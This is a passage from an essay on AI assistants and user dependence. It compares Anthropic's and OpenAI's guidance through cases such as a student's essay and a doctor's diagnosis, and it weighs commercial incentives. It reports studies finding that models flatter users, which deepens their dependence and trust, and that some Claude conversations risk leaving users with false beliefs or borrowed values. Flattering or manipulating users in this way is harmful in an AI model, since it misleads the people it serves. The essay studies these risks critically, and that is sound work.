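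OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's on this point. A model could apply Anthropic's test by judging for itself what the applicant would endorse, whereas OpenAI tells GPT to ask her. The two may rarely differ in practice, because Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what people really want.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an OpenAI example in which a user tells GPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, then later asks for a chocolate cake. GPT checks with her and places the order if she confirms that she wants an exception. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, GPT shouldn't ask her to confirm.

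Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A user could set a rule that takes considerable effort to undo. In January, the applicant might tell her assistant never to comment on a contract until she has written her own notes, and to delay any change to this rule until the next morning. This would be paternalistic only in a weak sense, since she chose the restriction herself. The danger is that an offer could expire at midnight, before a change to the rule takes effect. She could allow for emergencies when she sets the rule, but by Thursday night she may see most things as emergencies.

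### Three cases for the endorsement test

Suppose a student on a history course asks an assistant to write 1,500 words on the causes of the French Revolution. Anthropic's test is whether he would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant in this way. If he wants to become a historian, he would probably regret it, so under the test it would be better for the assistant to ask him questions and criticise his own draft. But he may be an engineer who needs the credit, and he might be happy never to write another history essay. He might even endorse cheating. The test covers only his own view of his reliance, so it leaves out his teacher, who needs to know what he can do, and his classmates, who wrote their own essays. An assistant that declined because of them would be acting for reasons of honesty and fairness, not for his own good. If a student has worked out the argument and only wants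 help with his English, a teacher might well approve.

A tired mother asks an agent to complete her tax return after her children are asleep. The test fairly clearly supports filling in the form for her, since she does this once a year, gains little from being good at it, and wants to go to bed. She is still responsible for what she signs, so the agent should show her the few entries that depend on facts only she knows, such as whether she used her car for work. It doesn't need to teach her tax law. The answer is less clear if she has just started a business and has to make tax decisions every month.

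**A junior doctor's diagnosis.** A first-year doctor asks an assistant what is wrong with a patient who has chest pain. On reflection, she would want both to diagnose this patient correctly and to be a good diagnostician in ten years. The test supports both aims but provides no way to weigh them against each other. The patient would object to any delay for the sake of her education, and his objection should take priority if the case is urgent. When there is time, the assistant could ask for her own diagnosis first, or wait and go through the case with her after the shift.

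She also lacks the facts to judge her reliance, because nobody knows how much skill she will lose or whether doctors will still need that skill in ten years. Reflection can help people see what they value, but it can't supply missing evidence, and two sensible doctors could reflect carefully and reach opposite conclusions.

For all three people, the test also applies to only one request at a time, so a person could endorse each of 200 requests and still regret the total. Refusing the 201st would be arbitrary. It would make more sense for the assistant to point out the pattern occasionally. For instance, it could tell the applicant that she has asked for a verdict on her last twelve contracts and written notes on none of them, and ask whether she is content with that.

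Reliance may also change what people value. A man who has let an assistant write for him for ten years may no longer care about writing and would sincerely endorse his dependence, though he might have just as sincerely preferred writing for himself if he had kept doing it. Asking whether he endorses his dependence after reflection may therefore not settle whether it is good for him, because the dependence may have changed the values he uses to judge it. In such cases, it seems reasonable to prefer whatever keeps more choices open, which means warning people before they lose a skill that would be hard to regain.

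### Whether assistants follow the rules

Both companies admit that their models fall short. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025), an outside test, used AI judges to compare 16 models from six developers with more than 100 published statements about how they should behave, and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. Those models are now old. OpenAI's own tests show compliance improving over time, although OpenAI notes that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer rules.

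The most direct evidence on dependence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used an AI classifier to examine about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. They rated the potential for false beliefs as severe in about one conversation in 1,300, for borrowed value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for actions against the user's values in about one in 6,000. Milder forms were far more common, at about one conversation in 50 to 70.

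In many of these exchanges, users asked Claude what they should do, or for the exact words to send to a partner, and accepted the reply with little resistance, without Claude pushing them. Some later wrote that they regretted sending a message that didn't sound like them, which is about the most direct evidence a researcher can get of someone failing the endorsement test.

Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or judgements. Ratings stayed high when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't found out it was false.

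These figures describe potential harm, since the researchers could rarely see what happened after a conversation ended. The classifier may also have misjudged some exchanges. The study mostly concerns personal decisions and beliefs, so it can't show how often Claude writes an essay for a student who wanted to learn.

Flattery makes the problem worse because it feels like good advice. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and said they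 were more willing to use it again. People don't always do what they tell researchers they will, but these results suggest that users' approval is a poor guide to whether an assistant is helping them to judge for themselves.

### What dependence is worth to a company

A company that sells subscriptions earns more when people stay. If a fixed share of subscribers leaves each month, the expected income from one subscriber is the monthly fee divided by that share. At $20 a month, an assistant that loses 5% of its subscribers each month earns $400 from each. If questions and hints annoy people enough to raise the losses to 6%, it earns about $333. This incentive can influence the company's products even if nobody there wants dependent users, as long as staff compare two versions and keep the one that people rate more highly or return to more often.

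The companies know about this incentive. Anthropic calls commercial success central to its mission, but wants people to return to Claude only because it does them good, as they would to a trusted friend. OpenAI has committed to training for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Clubic reports that OpenAI's rules also forbid GPT to push a paid plan on free users who say they are short of money and whose modest needs the free version meets.

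A company can also profit from lasting trust. If the applicant's assistant catches a mistake in her draft and saves her from a bad contract, she may remain a customer for years. If such experiences cut the share of customers who leave each month from 5% to 4%, the expected income from each customer rises to $500. Employers who pay for their staff's accounts have another reason to prefer candour, because they bear the cost of errors their staff miss.

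This reply is persuasive where users eventually find out whether the advice was good, as programmers quickly do when their code doesn't run. It is less persuasive for skills, which fade slowly and for many possible reasons, and for quarrels, where the flattered person may never hear the other side. Flattery increased trust in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a company could gain a great deal of trust without deserving it, at least for a while.

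Companies sometimes remove things that users may like. On the day it published the new Model Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT flatter users less on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. The notes give no reason for the difference, and the Plus and Pro model may already have flattered users less.

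Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is resisting the incentive, because only the company knows which versions it tested and why it chose one. It could publish how often its assistant gave finished answers to users who had asked to learn, and whether the versions it rejected did this less often but did worse on subscriptions.
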